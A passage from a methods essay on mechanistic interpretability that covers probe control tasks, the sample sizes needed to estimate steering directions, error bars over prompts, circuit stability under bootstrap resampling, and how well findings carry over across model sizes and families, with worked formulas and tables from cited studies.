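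*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control, so the best strategy is to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the probe and the activations together encode the labels, which penalises memorisation without a search for the right probe settings. The objection is a good reason not to treat selectivity as precise, but a control accuracy of 92.8 is still a clear warning that the probe can memorise labels.

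Control labels work best when they share the structure that a probe might exploit. For statements about cities, a researcher could give each city a fixed random label, regardless of the country named in the statement. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses similar controls for probes that predict whether patching in a particular activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success is more common early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they use information beyond position.

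A probe can be selective and still read the wrong property, so Barez and colleagues seem to claim too much when they take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the intended property. The truth probes that reversed their labels on negated statements, for example, would probably have passed a control with random labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) goes further by leaving whole types of scenario out of the training data and training a comparison probe on short letter sequences from the text alone. If the comparison probe does as well as the real one, the result may not depend on the model.

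### How the sample has to grow with the model's width

A direction needs a different calculation, because it can classify almost perfectly and still point largely the wrong way. Suppose the true difference between the two class means has length $D$, individual activations scatter around their class mean independently in each of the $d$ dimensions with standard deviation $s$, and the researcher has $n$ statements per class. Each estimated mean then has variance $s^2/n$ per dimension, and the difference between the two has variance $2s^2/n$. Over all $d$ dimensions, the expected squared length of the error is $2ds^2/n$.

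In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random error is almost at right angles to any fixed direction. By Pythagoras, the estimated difference has a length of about $\sqrt{D^2 + 2ds^2/n}$, of which $D$ lies along the true direction. The cosine of the angle between the two is therefore

$$\cos \approx \frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2 + 2ds^2/n}}.$$

A cosine of 1 means the estimate is exactly right, and a cosine of 0 means it is unrelated to the truth. Only the ratio $d/n$ matters, so a model twice as wide needs twice as many statements for an equally accurate estimate. The table gives the cosine for $D = 10s$.

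| Width $d$ | $n = 64$ | $n = 128$ | $n = 350$ | $n = 700$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (GPT-2 small) | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 4,096 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 8,192 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

A researcher who reuses the same 64 true and 64 false statements in each model will estimate the direction well in GPT-2 small and poorly in the widest model. The probe score won't show this, because even at a cosine of 0.53 with the true direction, the two classes lie $5.3s$ apart along the estimated direction, which gives an AUROC above 0.999 on new statements. But if the researcher steers with every direction scaled to the same length, the part of the steering push that lies along the true direction falls from 0.66 to 0.53 when the width doubles from 4,096 to 8,192. The wider model may then seem about a fifth less steerable only because the sample didn't grow with the width.

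Nobody can observe the true direction, but a researcher can split the statements into two halves and compute a direction from each. If the two directions have a cosine of $r$, the same assumptions give the quality of the direction from all the statements:

$$\cos \approx \sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}.$$

With 4,096 dimensions and 64 statements per class, the two halves would agree at about 0.28, for which the formula gives 0.66. For the formula to give 0.90, the halves would have to agree at about 0.68.

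Real activations don't scatter equally in all dimensions. The exact expression replaces $ds^2$ with the total variance $\sum_i \lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. One can also keep the original form and replace $d$ with an effective dimension. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) uses a standard one, the participation ratio:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

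It equals $d$ if all directions vary equally and 1 if all the variance is in a single direction. It replaces $d$ in the cosine formula if $s^2$ is defined as $\sum\lambda_i^2/\sum\lambda_i$, which is roughly the variance in the directions with most of the scatter.

The effective dimension can be far below the width. According to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), the update that a single layer of a Llama model adds to the residual stream lies mostly in 500 to 800 of 4,096 dimensions. If the whole stream had a similar effective dimension, say 650, then 64 statements per class would give a cosine of 0.91 in the example above.

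Discarding the dimensions with little variance would be risky, though. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that one or two directions carry most of the variance in the final layer of GPT-2 (the participation ratio is 1.4 in the small version). Keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 29.3 to 269. Steering along the high-variance directions barely changed the output. An error in those directions would therefore lower the cosine but do little harm to a steering experiment, so the cosine may overstate the damage.

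Because of these complications, measuring how quickly a direction stabilises is better than relying on the formula. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) did this using pairs of examples that differ in the behaviour of interest. For most datasets, the direction from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the direction from 500 pairs, and the direction from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95. The smaller sets were subsets of the 500 pairs, so some agreement was guaranteed, and pure noise would have given 0.45 at 100 pairs. Correcting for this overlap changes such high values little, lowering 0.90 to about 0.87. Matched pairs, such as "Chicago is in Canada" and "Chicago is in the United States", probably help because they share most of their wording, and any variation they share cancels in the difference.

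*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also found that, as the formula predicts, the raw difference between the means became shorter as the number of examples grew, while steering with it worked better. The extra length in small samples is mostly noise. These results are for the difference in means. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) examines an idealised case in which every pair differs by the same vector. The mean difference recovers that vector, but other common methods often miss its direction or length, so they need separate checks.

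### Error bars over prompts

Suppose that steering changes the model's answer on 32 of 64 false statements, a rate of 50 per cent. The 95 per cent margin for a rate $p$ from $n$ independent prompts is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is about ±12 percentage points in this case. Getting it down to ±5 takes 384 prompts. If two models each have a rate near 50 per cent on separate sets of 64 prompts, the margin on the difference between them is about ±17 points, so most differences of practical interest would be invisible. (These margins cover prompts only. Error bars over models are a separate matter.)

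An average can also hide large differences between prompts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering raised the average score for the intended answer but moved 29 to 43 per cent of individual samples in the opposite direction. A second model with the same average might have no such samples. Reporting the share of prompts that move the wrong way takes no extra work and gives other researchers another result to check.

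The formula for the margin assumes that the prompts are independent, and prompts from one template aren't. If the model misreads a template, it will tend to fail on all the prompts made from it. With $m$ prompts per template and a correlation of $\rho$ between the results of two prompts from the same template, $n$ prompts are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 64 prompts from four templates and a correlation of 0.2 (an invented value). They count as 16 prompts, and the margin grows from ±12 to almost ±25 points. Generating more prompts from the same templates hardly helps, because even a million of them would count as about 20. New templates are worth much more.

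The same reasoning applies to anything that recurs across prompts, such as the objects in the study by Moghadasi and Ghaderi. GPT-2 small got 79.7 per cent of their 300 prompts right, and the simple formula gives a margin of ±4.6 points. But the failure rate was 93.3 per cent for "the keys" and between 0 and 16.2 per cent for the other seven objects. Leaving out "the keys" raises accuracy to 92.5 per cent. For a claim about objects in general, the effective sample size is closer to eight than to 300, and the margin is more than 20 points. The eight objects came from the original study of the task, and interpretability researchers had treated them as interchangeable.

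### Circuits that change with the sample

Circuits are harder to determine than rates because a researcher has to select a few connections out of thousands. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much this selection depends on the prompts and the method. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on three tasks: naming the indirect object, choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject, and completing a sentence with a year later than one already mentioned.

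The method applies activation patching to each connection $e$ between two components. With a normal input $x$ and an altered one $x_{\text{corr}}$, the connection's score is the change in the output:

$$S(e) = Y\big(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big),$$

where $M_e$ is the activation that passes along the connection and $Y$ a measure of the model's answer. Averaging $S$ over many inputs and keeping the connections with the largest effects gives a circuit. The exact calculation takes separate runs of the model for every connection and input, so most researchers estimate $S$ from gradients instead. Méloux and colleagues used one family of such estimates, edge attribution patching.

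The scores varied widely across inputs even before any selection. In GPT-2 small, where the exact calculation was feasible, the standard deviation of a connection's score was often about half its mean. With the gradient estimate, it was often larger than the mean.

They used the bootstrap to see how this affects circuits. They drew 100 new datasets from the original by picking prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and searched for a circuit in each. They compared each pair of circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections the two share divided by the number that occur in either. For example, two circuits with 20 connections each that share 16 have an index of 16/24, or about 0.67. The table gives the average over all pairs.

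| Model | Later year | Indirect object | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | – | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The circuit for verb agreement in GPT-2 small had only one connection, which makes its perfect score less impressive. Many of the unstable circuits were also poor explanations. On the indirect-object task, the bootstrap circuits in the two Llama models gave a different answer from the full model on about two thirds of the prompts. Méloux and colleagues conclude that reliable circuits are harder to find in larger models. That may be right, but GPT-2 and Llama come from different developers and differ in much more than size, so these results can't separate the effect of scale from that of model family.

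New datasets from the same generator gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.79, and paraphrased prompts 0.80, compared with 0.56 for the bootstrap. Méloux and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the general mechanism is more stable under changes in wording than the exact connections are under sampling noise. But new datasets also contain sampling noise, in theory about as much as bootstrap ones. On the indirect-object task in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits' predictions also differed from the full model's on 15 per cent of prompts with new datasets and 66 per cent with the bootstrap. The two conditions probably differed in some other way, so the bootstrap figures may understate how stable the circuits are.

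Changing the method had an even larger effect. Méloux and colleagues ran seven variants on the same data, with different gradient estimates, replacement activations and ways of averaging, and compared each circuit with the median one. In the instruction-following model, the lowest overlap on the indirect-object task was 0.071, where a circuit of nine connections shared only one with a median circuit of six. The lowest on the later-year task was 0.086, where a circuit of ten connections shared three with a median circuit of 28. Yet six of the seven later-year circuits were about equally faithful, disagreeing with the full model on 19 or 20 per cent of prompts. Researchers therefore can't use faithfulness to choose which of these circuits to look for in a second model.

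The Jaccard index can be low even when one circuit contains all of another, if their sizes differ greatly. In Llama-3.2-1B, one variant had a Jaccard index of only 0.016 with the median circuit for the indirect object. The variant had 448 connections, and we can infer from these figures that they included all seven in the median circuit. Reporting circuit sizes along with the index helps readers avoid concluding that such circuits have little in common.

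Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting every circuit's average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap datasets, along with the variation in its error. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum index for calling a circuit stable. In the table above, only the circuit with one connection reaches it. They also recommend that researchers justify their settings, repeat the search with other reasonable settings, and vary the altered input. When they created the altered input by adding random noise to the original, the circuits in GPT-2 small changed with the amount of noise. Their evidence comes from one family of methods and three simple tasks, and the index gives a minor connection the same weight as a vital one.

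A circuit that falls short may still contain connections worth testing in another model. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 small while varying everything at once. Of the 32,491 possible connections, only 464 appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30 per cent of the circuits. The most frequent one, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5 per cent. Claims about the few connections that nearly always recur are much safer to take to a second model than claims about any whole circuit.

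The bootstrap can make a direction look more stable than it is, because the resampled datasets all share the errors of the original sample. In the example with 4,096 dimensions and 64 statements per class, two bootstrap directions would have a cosine of about 0.64, while directions from two fresh samples would have a cosine of only 0.44. If the model had no truth direction, two bootstrap directions would still have a cosine of about 0.5, but directions from two separate halves of the statements would have a cosine close to 0.

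## Testing a larger model of the same family

Once a result holds across new prompts and repeated runs in model M, the next step is to test it in a larger model of the same family. If it fails there, that suggests scale is the cause. Scale can make a result fail in several ways, and each shows up differently in the measurements.

| Why the result fails | What the researcher sees |
|---|---|
| The small model can't do the task | Its answers are no better than chance, while the larger model's are |
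| The larger model does the task another way | Both models do the task, but disabling the counterparts of the small model's components, even all together, barely affects the larger one, and disabling other components does |
| The larger model spreads the work over more components, or has spare ones | Disabling one component does little, and disabling several together does a lot |
| The larger model represents the concept at another depth or more abstractly | The best layer moves to a different share of the depth, or a direction from one kind of text now works on other kinds too |

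### Tasks that small models can't do

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, at 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters. The models answered exam questions by giving the letter of one of four options. The two smaller models chose the right letter 25 and 26 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give, and the largest 68 per cent. When scored on the text of the answer instead of its letter, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 32 per cent. It seems to have been able to identify a few of the right answers but not to give their letters, so it probably had no letter-choosing circuit to find.

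The standard methods worked on the 70-billion-parameter model. Of its 5,200 attention heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80 per cent of the positive direct contributions to the right letter, and patching in those 45 recovered almost all of the model's performance. Some of the heads attend to the letter of the correct option and copy it. It was harder to establish how they find that letter. A feature for "the nth item in a list" fitted the ordinary questions, but it only partly explained the heads' behaviour when random letters replaced A to D. The experiment shows that methods developed on small models can run on a large one, but not that a small model's circuit recurs there, because the small models couldn't do the task and so had no circuit to compare.

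Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, advise that a model should generally do a task well before anyone analyses how it does it. By that standard, GPT-2 small is suitable for few tasks. It named the indirect object correctly in 92 per cent of cases, but scored 6 per cent on multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, 3 per cent on easy school science and zero on addition. Llama 3.1 8B scored 92, 93 and 96 per cent on those three. Mueller and colleagues warn that GPT-2 small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data. They don't test this, but the warning applies to the large part of the circuit literature that studies only GPT-2 small.

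A model that fails a task may still have part of the mechanism. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave five Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", and a model has to select the noun to choose "an" over "a". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that called for it, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models fell in between.

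Hanna and Ameisen then used transcoders, auxiliary networks that express an MLP's computation in terms of a few active features, and found features for the coming noun that were already active before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely in cases the model had answered correctly. Multiplying them by five in cases it had answered incorrectly made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, while multiplying random features didn't help. The mid-sized models had far fewer of these features active when they failed than when they succeeded. Looking only at the answers would have missed this, so a model size that scores poorly is still worth testing, though with lower expectations.

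### The same algorithm in different heads

The best evidence that a mechanism can recur across sizes comes from the Pythia suite. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at points spread over 300 billion tokens of training. For each of four tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the full model's performance. The tasks were naming the indirect object, making a verb agree with its subject, completing a year with a later one, and choosing the pronoun that fits a name.

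In one study of indirect object identification, researchers worked out the algorithm in a 160-million-parameter model and tested each step in larger models of the same family. They ablated the heads that should carry out a step, then divided the resulting damage by the damage from ablating everything that could feed into that step. In every size from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that write the answer. The 70-million model never learned the task. The individual heads were much less stable than the algorithm. In the 160-million model, one name mover stopped copying names after about 30 billion training tokens, and other heads took over while the model's performance held steady. The algorithm also differed slightly between sizes, as the larger models had heads that detect duplicate names and the 160-million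 model did not.

Circuits also had more components in larger models. Tigges and colleagues report correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.72 for the indirect-object and verb-agreement tasks, 0.9 for the later-year task and 0.6 for the pronoun task. Pythia has only six sizes in this range, and with six points a correlation of 0.72 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.97. The growth is plausible, but only the correlation for the later-year task is clearly different from zero.

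In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) measured concentration by counting how many heads one has to ablate to destroy 80 per cent of the performance. On the indirect-object task, the count was five in Pythia 160M, two in the 1.4-billion model and three in the 6.9-billion one. In three sizes of Qwen2.5 it was always one, which Venkatesh attributes to the type of attention, not to scale. So a larger model does not always rely on more heads, at least on a task this easy.

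Task difficulty matters when comparing model sizes. Tigges and colleagues chose their tasks partly because small models can do them, and they think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions, would show different trends. I would add that any study that needs models of every size to succeed will leave out the tasks on which a new mechanism is most likely to appear.

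Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) sought less direct evidence about larger models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They studied 34 transformers to test whether induction heads account for most of in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads further into a text. In every model with more than one layer, the heads formed during the same short phase of training as most of this improvement. When a change to the architecture shifted when the heads could form, the improvement shifted too. In small models, ablating the heads removed much of the improvement.

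Olsson and colleagues call their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning strong and causal in small models without MLPs, medium and causal in small models with MLPs, and medium and only correlational in large models. They argue that many of their measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones, so the simplest explanation is that the mechanism stays the same. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but one measurement can change smoothly while another jumps.

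### A mechanism that only the largest model uses

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found a possible sign of rhyme planning that increased sharply with model size. Ma and Rui had models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families complete rhyming couplets, with a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright". If a model plans its rhyme, information about the rhyme might gather at the line break, before the second line begins. They used a linear probe at the line break to predict the rhyming word, which came eight tokens later on average, and compared its accuracy with that of a probe one token further on. In Gemma-3, the line-break probe's advantage in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In the other two families, only the largest models showed a clear advantage.

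They then patched the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching layer 33 made the second line end in the new rhyme 63 per cent of the time. This figure rests on only five pairs of prompts, but its interval, 48 to 78 per cent, is far from zero. The effect was close to zero in every other model, including the smaller Gemmas, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. The patching results suggest that many models contain the information but only one uses it, whereas the probe results alone would suggest a mechanism that strengthens steadily with size.

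In the same model, several heads jointly influence the rhyme. Patching any single head at the line break had no measurable effect, and patching the three heads that attend most to the rhyme word had almost none. Patching the top five together produced the new rhyme 46 per cent of the time. A researcher who tested heads one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested couplets, and their results for Qwen-3 are consistent with this. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the final word to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time in the larger models. But the words leading up to it didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the original ones had, so there was little sign that the upcoming rhyme influences earlier words in these models.

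### A signal that moves through the layers

Several groups have studied evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model represents the difference between a test and real use. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, fitted probes in 15 models and reported that the signal grows with model size along a power law. The main analysis included five sizes of Gemma-3 but at most two of any other family. They left out Qwen because its pattern was anomalous, which they linked to reports that Qwen models had been trained on benchmark data.

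In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) included Qwen again and tested more model sizes. Manek computed the probe direction as the difference in means over 203 pairs of prompts, then tested it on 200 evaluation prompts and 200 deployment prompts. Manek also asked each model directly which kind of prompt it had been given.

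| Model | Best AUROC | Relative depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 0.560 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 0.610 |
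| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 0.507 |

AUROC does not rise steadily with model size in either family. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a 95 per cent margin of error of about ±0.05. The drop in Qwen from 3 to 7 billion parameters is therefore probably real, but the drop from 14 to 32 billion could be chance. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the benchmark, which weakens the case for leaving Qwen out.

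The best layer moves from near the end of the network in the smaller models to near the beginning in the larger Qwen models. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models represent the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is available early on. But the probe in the 14-billion model may be detecting a difference in vocabulary between the two sets of prompts. The probe reads the input to each layer, and in a model with 48 layers, a relative depth of 0.02 is the input to the first layer. Attention has not yet combined any words at that point, so each vector depends only on its own token. Since the score is an average over tokens, the probe can use only which words occur in the prompt. Testing for abstraction would require checking, at each model size, whether the direction also works on prompts with a different style and vocabulary.

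The position of the best layer can also change easily. If a probe does about equally well at both ends of a network, a tiny change in either score can move the maximum from one end to the other. A plot of the score at every layer would show whether the signal had moved or just had two peaks of similar height.

### Running a size series

Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Among the 15 possible pairs of Manek's six Qwen models, the larger model has the higher AUROC in seven and the lower in eight, so two researchers who each tested one pair could easily report opposite trends. At least three sizes are needed to detect a bend in the trend, and more are better, preferably spaced by a constant factor, such as 1, 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters. "Size" also needs a definition. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) includes a Gemma-4 model with 26 billion parameters, of which only 4 billion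 are active for any token, so its place in the series depends on which figure is used.

The researcher should run the behavioural check before measuring anything inside the models, using the same prompts as the internal tests. Many measures divide by the size of the behaviour, so a weak behaviour can inflate them. In a model that can hardly tell true statements from false ones, for instance, the denominator of the steering effect for truth might be only 0.02, and a shift of 0.01 would then count as an effect of 0.5. For such a model, the researcher should report the raw shift and note that a model of this size fails the task.

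Models of every size should be tested on the same prompts, with more prompts for wider models where estimating a direction requires them. Venkatesh's results on factual recall show how much the choice of prompts matters. When each Pythia model was tested on the facts it could recall, the number of heads that had to be ablated to cause 80 per cent damage fell with size, from 135 to 36 to 4. On the 84 facts that all three models could recall, the number went from 135 to 50 to 93. The first comparison confounds model size with the difficulty of the facts, and the second includes only facts that even the smallest model can recall, so it is safest to report both.

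A prompt can favour one model over another even when both receive the same wording. In tests of introspective report, researchers add the direction for a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method, along with control trials in which nothing is injected. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* reports that all its models above 1 billion parameters do better than chance and that the ability generally grows with size. On one task, comparing the strength of injections, three Gemma-4 models scored about 85, 90 and 95 per cent. But *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that changing the framing and background information in the prompt raised detection in a 32-billion Qwen model from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent. The wording of a single prompt could therefore explain a much smaller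 difference between two sizes, so a series needs several wordings at every size.

To choose a layer in the larger model, the researcher starts at the same relative depth as in the smaller one, then tests all the other layers and picks the best using a separate set of statements. Matching by depth alone can go badly wrong. In Qwen2.5 3B, the best layer was at 0.97 of the depth, which corresponds to layer 47 of 48 in the 14-billion-parameter model, but the best layer in that model was the first. The causal test should follow the same sweep and include groups of components as well as single ones.

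The last step is to plot the effect against the logarithm of model size, with error bars and the behavioural score beside it. In an invented example, the steering effect might be 0.05, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.58 at 1, 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters, while the models label 52, 80, 94 and 97 per cent of the statements correctly. With a pass mark of 0.40, this is one failure and three passes. The plot also shows that the effect appears together with the ability and then levels off. That is a more encouraging sign that the effect will hold at 70 billion parameters than if it had peaked at 3 billion and fallen since. The slope of such a plot should be treated with caution, because a few points give little information about the scatter. For a straight line through three points, the 95 per cent interval for the slope extends 12.7 standard errors to each side, compared with 2.8 for six points.

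### How much small models say about large ones

*Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) argues for relying on small models because interventions that work in them should carry over predictably to large ones. Its reasons are that representations become more alike as models grow and that capabilities improve smoothly with size. Both reasons are open to doubt. The claim of convergence rests on the fragile similarity measures that Barez and colleagues discuss, and Ma and Rui's results show that smooth improvement in what models can do is compatible with an abrupt change in how one of them does it.

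A more direct test is to predict a large model's circuit from a small one's. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a map that turns importance scores for a small model's components into scores for a larger model's components (*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*). They graded the resulting circuits by how much of the larger model's behaviour the circuits preserve, averaged over many circuit sizes. The figures below are for multiple-choice questions. The last column, which is not in their paper, uses a random map's score as the baseline instead of zero.

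| Models | Random map | Trained map | Circuit found directly | Recovery as reported | Recovery above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |

The full recovery in the first row owes something to a weak comparison, since the circuit found directly in the 3-billion model scored less than half as much as the one in the 8-billion model. The other rows show that the small model's circuit carries some information about the larger one, but not much. A simpler map that used only relative depth and the type of component did no better than a random one. (It couldn't distinguish between the heads in a layer, so this doesn't prove that depth is uninformative.)

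Studies disagree about how well small models predict larger ones, partly because they try to predict different things. On simple tasks that every size can do, a small model has been a fairly good guide to the algorithm that larger ones use, as Tigges and colleagues found. It has been a poor guide to which heads carry out the algorithm and how many there are, and in the case of the couplets, to whether a model relies on information that a probe can read. A researcher who can study only a small model should therefore choose a task that the model does well and make claims about the algorithm. Even if three or four sizes agree, they share one developer's data and training recipe, so the result could still be peculiar to that family.

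## Choosing a second family and making the comparison fair

Testing a model from another family shows whether a result is specific to one developer's models, but it also introduces many differences that testing a larger model from the same family usually doesn't.

| What differs | How it can affect the result |
|---|---|
| Training data | One model knows facts or concepts that the other doesn't, or has already seen the test statements |
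| Tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens | A name that is one token in one model is two or three in the other |
| Attention design | "One head" is a different amount of machinery in each model |
| Post-training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions | One model answers directly while the other explains, hedges or refuses |
| Chat format, the markers around each turn of a conversation | The last token before the answer is a marker in one model and a word in the other |

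Even a different developer doesn't guarantee a fully independent model, since families can share training data or ancestry.

### One small model and one large one

A common design pairs a small model of family A with a large model of family B. Suppose that the steering effect $E$ is 0.60 in small A and 0.10 in large B (invented numbers). The difference between them is the sum of two others:

$$E_{B,\text{large}} - E_{A,\text{small}} = \big(E_{A,\text{large}} - E_{A,\text{small}}\big) + \big(E_{B,\text{large}} - E_{A,\text{large}}\big).$$

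One bracket is the effect of size within family A, and the other is the difference between the families at the large size. Both contain large A, which nobody measured, so the drop of 0.50 could come from either. At least three situations fit the two results equally well:

| Situation | Small A | Large A | Small B | Large B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effect disappears with size | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
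| Family B lacks the effect | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Only the large B model lacks it | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Agreement is easier to interpret. If both models had an effect near 0.60, the result would have held despite a change in both size and family, which is better evidence of generality than agreement between two sizes of A. The two changes could in principle cancel out, with size adding 0.30 and family B subtracting the same amount. That would matter for a claim about the effect's strength, but not for a claim that both models have the effect.

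A difference between two models from different families can be mistaken for an effect of size. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports a steering effect of 22.9, on its own scale, in Gemma-2-27B, compared with 4.5 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 5.5 in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and 7.1 in Qwen2.5-72B. Gemma's result is the unusual one, and size explains little. Someone who tested only Gemma and Llama might conclude that steering loses four fifths of its strength as models grow. The paper draws no conclusion about size from these models because they mix families, and examines that question only in a series of Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters.

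### Two sizes of each family

The remedy is to measure a small and a large model from each family. The four results give the effect of size in each family and the difference between the families at each size. They also show whether size matters more in one family than in the other, which statisticians call an interaction.

Averaging makes the design efficient. If each of the four effects has an independent margin of error of ±0.10, the difference between one small and one large model has a margin of ±0.14. The average of the two size differences has a margin of ±0.10, and so does the average of the two family differences. The interaction has the widest margin, ±0.20, so a researcher who wants to measure it precisely needs more prompts per model.

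Some researchers can do only three runs. If one run uses the studied model, small A, they can choose the models for the other two in three ways.

| Runs | What they compare | When to choose them |
|---|---|---|
| Small A, large A, large B | Sizes within A, and families among large models | The conclusion is about large models |
| Small A, small B, large B | Families among small models, and sizes within B | The conclusion is about family B, or no large A is available |
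| Small A, large A, small B | The studied model with one that differs in size and one that differs in family | The aim is to learn which change matters, with only one large model to run |

With the last choice, the researcher has to predict large B from the other three models. If size has the same effect in both families, the prediction is $E_{A,\text{large}} + E_{B,\text{small}} - E_{A,\text{small}}$. This prediction can be badly wrong. In Ma and Rui's work on couplets, patching the line break had almost no effect in the smaller Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models or in Qwen3-32B, so the formula predicts almost no effect in Gemma-3-27B, the only model where patching worked. A researcher who needs to know about large B should therefore run it and leave out something else.

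With only two runs, it is best to change one thing, by testing either large A or small B.

### Does attention design matter more than size?

Venkatesh compared three sizes of Pythia with three sizes of Qwen2.5, so the study can separate the effect of size from that of family. The tasks include naming the indirect object, recalling facts, and induction, in which the model continues a repeated pattern in a random sequence of tokens. The table gives the number of attention heads one has to ablate to cause 80 per cent damage. For fact recall, the counts use only facts that all three models in a family could recall.

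| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | can't do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The Qwen counts are lower on every task. Venkatesh concludes that architecture matters more than size, and attributes the difference to grouped-query attention.

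An attention head computes three vectors from each token, called a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and an earlier token's key determines how much attention the earlier token gets, and the head then adds up the values in proportion to the attention. In Pythia, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, each head still has its own queries but shares its keys and values with the other heads in its group. With $h$ query heads and $n_{kv}$ key-value heads in a layer, the output of query head $i$ is

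$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_g^{T}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)V_g, \qquad g = \lfloor i/r \rfloor, \quad r = h/n_{kv},$$

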